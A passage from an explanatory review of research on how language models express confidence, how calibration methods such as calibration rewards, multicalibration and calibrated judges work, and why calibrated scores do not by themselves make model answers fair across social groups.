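A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested two changes. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong responses, but had mixed effects on how much they learned. Learners can't tell which responses are wrong if the chatbot expresses uncertainty about all of them, and some used it less. A more concise chatbot helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, which fits the finding that length increases trust without adding insight.

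Wrong feedback is harder for students to notice when it praises a mistake than when it marks a correct answer wrong, because praise gives them no reason to object. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites evidence from an earlier study of AI grading, *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues), that feedback calling a wrong answer right is harmful for this reason.

A model that seems careful may also make people less alert to its errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) planted errors in responses from a model that first asked clarifying questions. People identified 23 percent of the errors close to what the model had asked about and 37 percent of the others.

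Teachers who check AI output do not reliably correct its errors. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which teachers reviewed identical student work with a wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. When the score was too harsh, the study's measure of unfairness in grading was 22 percent larger with the AI label, but the label made no significant difference when the score was too lenient. Dolan's (2026) *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* reports that teachers in the study said they distrusted AI, so people's stated trust in a system may not predict what they do with its output.

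### Do readers take up stereotypes?

None of these studies measured whether readers adopt a stereotype from a confident explanation. The "human bias" in the title of Sun and colleagues' paper refers to overconfidence. The questions in these experiments were mostly about science, trivia or forecasts, where errors rarely concern a social group.

Sun and colleagues compared men and women as readers but found no consistent difference in how overconfidence spread. When readers saw only the model's answer, overconfidence rose by about 6 points for women and 4 for men. When they also saw the model's confidence, it rose by 7 for women and 10 for men.

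A reader can accept a wrong answer without absorbing the stereotype behind it. GPT-5.1, for example, made an unfounded diagnosis of an HIV-related kidney disease in a patient described as homosexual. A doctor could accept that diagnosis and still not suspect HIV in the next gay patient with kidney failure, so only a test on later patients would show whether the doctor had taken up the stereotype. An experiment could show doctors either this explanation or one with an equally wrong diagnosis unrelated to the stereotype, each in confident or hedged wording. The doctors would then diagnose new patients without the model's help. If confident wording increased HIV diagnoses among the new gay patients only after the stereotyped explanation, that would be direct evidence that confidence helps spread bias to readers.

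## Does better-calibrated confidence reduce bias?

Better calibration makes a model's confidence a more accurate guide to how likely its answers are to be correct, but it does little by itself to make the content of those answers fair. The main exception is a decision that follows directly from a confidence score, such as which of two essays a model ranks higher, because correcting the score can change the decision.

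In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight models only to express their uncertainty honestly, by adding hedges that match their sampling agreement while changing the answers as little as possible. For OLMo2 13B, the match between wording and sampling agreement (cMFG) rose from .52 to .78 on one set of questions, and accuracy on three sets fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. If a model attributed a woman's chest pain to anxiety in nine of ten samples, this training would teach it to write that anxiety is "very likely" the cause. The hedge would describe the model's behaviour accurately, but the woman would still get a stereotyped answer.

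### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes those with a higher reward more likely. Reasoning models usually earn one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, which rewards guessing just as most tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence too, and subtracted the Brier penalty from its reward. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

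reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | .75 | −.25 | .45 |
| 70% | .91 | −.49 | .49 |
| 90% | .99 | −.81 | .45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | .40 |

The model's average score is highest when it states its confidence honestly. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating p scores p² on average. That is .49 for an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right and .16 for one with a 40 percent chance, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

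The first term of the reward keeps a model from benefiting from deliberately wrong answers. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by writing a wrong answer and stating 0 percent confidence. Adding the first term would not prevent this with every proper scoring rule. The log loss, for example, has no upper limit on its penalty. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn .5 − .69, or −.19, on average, which is less than the 0 a deliberately wrong answer would earn.

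The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Rewarding only correctness gave an accuracy of 63.0 percent, an ECE of .37 and an AUROC of .50. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1 percent, ECE was .03 and AUROC was .69. On six other sets of questions, RLCR's ECE was .21, which is still high but much better than the .46 from rewarding only correctness. Telling the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on the original task only from .37 to .34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

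### Why the training can fail

A model can learn to use a confidence value only if it sometimes states that value. In their September 2026 work on confidence priors, Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three reasoning models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers had a stated confidence below 50 percent, even though many were wrong. They prove that the training signal for a confidence value shrinks as the model becomes less likely to state it. A model that nearly always writes "95 percent" therefore gets very little training signal for writing "30 percent", however well the reward is designed.

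RLCR did not raise Qwen3-8B's AUROC during training, but in the final tests on eight sets of mathematics problems, AUROC was .824 after RLCR, compared with .719 for the original model. The reward evidently improved discrimination on those problems.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole scale. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence:

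target = ½ × (share of attempts that were right) + ½ × y

If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the target is .80 for a right attempt and .30 for a wrong one, so the average target across all 50 equals the true rate of .60. The training then uses equal numbers of examples for each target value. The training teaches the model to state low confidence on its wrong attempts without teaching it to imitate their reasoning. With this stage added, RLCR's ECE fell from .145 to .086 on mathematics and from .312 to .182 on eight other sets of questions. On those eight sets, AUROC rose only from .694 to .713.

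*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that training can fail when it lacks low-confidence examples. The preregistered plan was to have Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then train it to state a confidence that matched how many of its ten answers were right. To avoid teaching the model falsehoods, the training set included only questions whose most common answer was right. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Gemma learned to state near-maximum confidence almost every time, and its AUROC fell from .554 to .509.

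Restoring the missing questions raised AUROC to .774. A control version with shuffled confidence targets stayed at .501, so the model had learned more than a format. But its stated confidence was now always either 5 or 95 percent. Answers given at 5 percent were right 22.3 percent of the time, and those given at 95 percent were right 77.1 percent of the time, so both values were off by more than 17 points. Accuracy also fell from 57.2 to 49.7 percent. It had fallen just as far in the failed version, so the wrong answers in the new training set can't be the main cause. This fix was not part of the registered plan and was tested on one small model, so the result needs repeating.

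### Calibration within many groups

None of this training checks whether confidence is equally honest for different groups. Multicalibration does, by requiring calibration within every listed group, even where groups overlap. The basic algorithm in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* works on finished scores and leaves the model alone:

1. For each group and confidence level, compare the confidence with the share of answers that were right.
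2. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by how many answers it contains.
3. Replace the confidence of those answers with the share that were right.
4. Repeat until the error in every group is small enough.

The repetition is necessary because correcting the scores for older patients, say, may upset those for women.

Calibration results depend on how answers are grouped. In one test on computer-security questions, answers with 70 to 80 percent confidence looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1 percent and an accuracy of 74.7 percent. But accuracy was only 50.0 percent when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning text, and 90.6 percent otherwise. Calibrating by topic alone could not reveal this difference. Adding groups based on the reasoning improved the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0 percent over topic groups alone.

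For the model that was 80 percent confident in its medical answers about both men and women, multicalibration would change its confidence to 90 percent for men and 70 percent for women, matching its accuracy for each group. A doctor could then see that the answers about women are less reliable, but those answers would still be wrong three times as often as the answers about men.

The result is different when the score determines the verdict. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to models that judge which of two responses a person would prefer. Such judges may favour the response shown first, the longer one, or one from their own model family. The method, CaLLM, treats each of these biases as miscalibration within a group:

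1. The judge states its confidence that the first response is better.
2. A language model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its content. CaLLM takes the difference between the two lists and compresses it.
3. An algorithm called MCGrad uses these differences and the original confidence to find cases where the judge departs consistently from human preferences.
4. MCGrad corrects the confidence. If the new value falls on the other side of 50 percent, the verdict changes.

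Across five datasets, CaLLM typically reduced the calibration error linked to position by 64 percent, to length by 60 percent and to model family by 46 percent. No other method tested reduced these errors by more than 36, 22 and 31 percent, respectively. CaLLM also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Specifying which response was longer cut the length error by about another third, although CaLLM had already detected much of that bias without this information.

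These are good results for grading, but none of the groups were social groups. According to the paper's ethics statement, lower error within groups does not guarantee fairness. CaLLM may fail to protect groups missing from its data, and it learns from human preferences that may be biased. If the raters marked down essays written in a particular dialect, a well-calibrated judge would mark them down too. CaLLM also corrects only the verdict, so any written feedback would need separate checks.

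Reducing bias can also improve calibration. When Fein and colleagues weakened reward models' preference for confident wording, calibration improved in three of the models.

### Calibrated scores and unequal errors

Scores that are perfectly calibrated within each group can still have very different error rates across groups. This problem became well known through COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

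Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that these two kinds of fairness generally conflict. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who have the property being predicted, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people with the property). Meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

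Suppose a model estimates the chance that a student's answer is correct, and marks the answer correct if the estimate is above 50 percent. It gives every answer an estimate of either 90 or 40 percent. In each of two classes of 100 students, exactly 90 percent of the answers given the higher estimate are correct, and exactly 40 percent of those given the lower estimate are correct.

| | Class A | Class B |
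|---|---|---|
| Answers given 90% | 80 (72 correct) | 20 (18 correct) |
| Answers given 40% | 20 (8 correct) | 80 (32 correct) |
| Average estimate for correct answers | 85% | 58% |
| Average estimate for wrong answers | 60% | 42% |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Wrong answers marked correct | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

A student in class B who answers correctly is more than six times as likely to lose the mark. Further calibration cannot help, because the estimates are already calibrated. A more informative grader could help, because the conflict disappears as prediction becomes perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one condition over the others. In this case, though, the students in class B have a strong complaint that a low ECE for each class would not resolve.

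### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Another safeguard is to act on a model's confident answers and send the rest to a person. This catches low-confidence errors but misses high-confidence ones. In the tutoring study by Arronte Alvarez and Fincham, referring every label with a confidence below 70 would have caught about 32 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's roughly 790 errors. A threshold of 80 would have caught about 220, but it probably would also have referred many correct labels, because Sonnet's average confidence in those was only 85.

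Declining low-confidence cases can also protect some groups less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested older models that sort text or images into categories. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers kept only the most confident half of the answers. Accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst-performing group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next worst. On a test of hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model declined more cases, because the model was confident in many of its errors on that group. Declining helped every group when the models had first been trained to be about equally accurate across groups, which is a good reason to reduce gaps in accuracy before relying on referral.

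Setting a separate threshold for each group can limit every group's error rate, but *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that groups for which the model makes more errors then get fewer answers. Models can decline cases at similar rates across groups, however. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models predicting how students would do on mathematics questions declined 19 to 22 percent of cases for female, male and unspecified-gender students. They declined more often for older students, probably because those students' questions were harder.

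Referral can disadvantage the people it is meant to protect. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, point out that loan applicants from groups with sparse credit records may wait longer and depend more on the judgement of individual loan officers. They prefer to show the officer every prediction, with a yellow flag on uncertain ones. They argue that this is safer under UK discrimination law, but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions.

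Flagging uncertain answers still misses errors that a model makes confidently. Testoni and Calixto found that GPT-4.1-mini became less accurate on questions about gay patients while its confidence barely changed, and they want developers to test referral rules across identity groups. To find mistakes that no confidence threshold can catch, a clinic could also take a random sample of the model's confident answers for each group and have doctors answer the same questions before seeing what the model said.

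### Offering several interpretations

A confidence value makes sense only if there is a right answer, but some social judgements are open to more than one reasonable interpretation. *Beyond Quantification* (2025) calls this hermeneutic uncertainty. A teacher can estimate how well a student knows grammar from test scores, but more scores may not settle whether an unusual reading of a novel reflects cultural bias or weak analysis.

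Arronte Alvarez and Fincham suggest that tutors should offer several reasoned interpretations of a social remark instead of one authoritative verdict. Suppose a student learning English writes, "In my village the women do the cooking." The student may be describing a custom, approving of it or complaining about it. A tutor that labels the sentence a stereotype with 90 percent confidence hides these other readings. It could instead explain how readers might take the sentence and ask what the student meant. The student's reply would provide information about the intended meaning that recalibrating the tutor's confidence could not.

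*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) similarly argues that people may not realise an answer needs interpretation if it comes without a hedge. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) proposes judging AI systems partly on how well they handle ambiguity, because removing ambiguity is not always the goal.

Offering several interpretations suits only open questions. GPT-5.1's diagnosis of an HIV-related kidney disease was unfounded, and listing it among three possibilities would still present the stereotype to the doctor. The model also chooses which interpretations to offer, so it might read a remark generously when one student makes it and as hostile when another does. Researchers could check for this by changing only the description of the student. These works argue for offering several interpretations but do not test whether it reduces bias. The closest evidence is a small, inconclusive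 trial by Palod and colleagues of explanations that argued for and against an answer.
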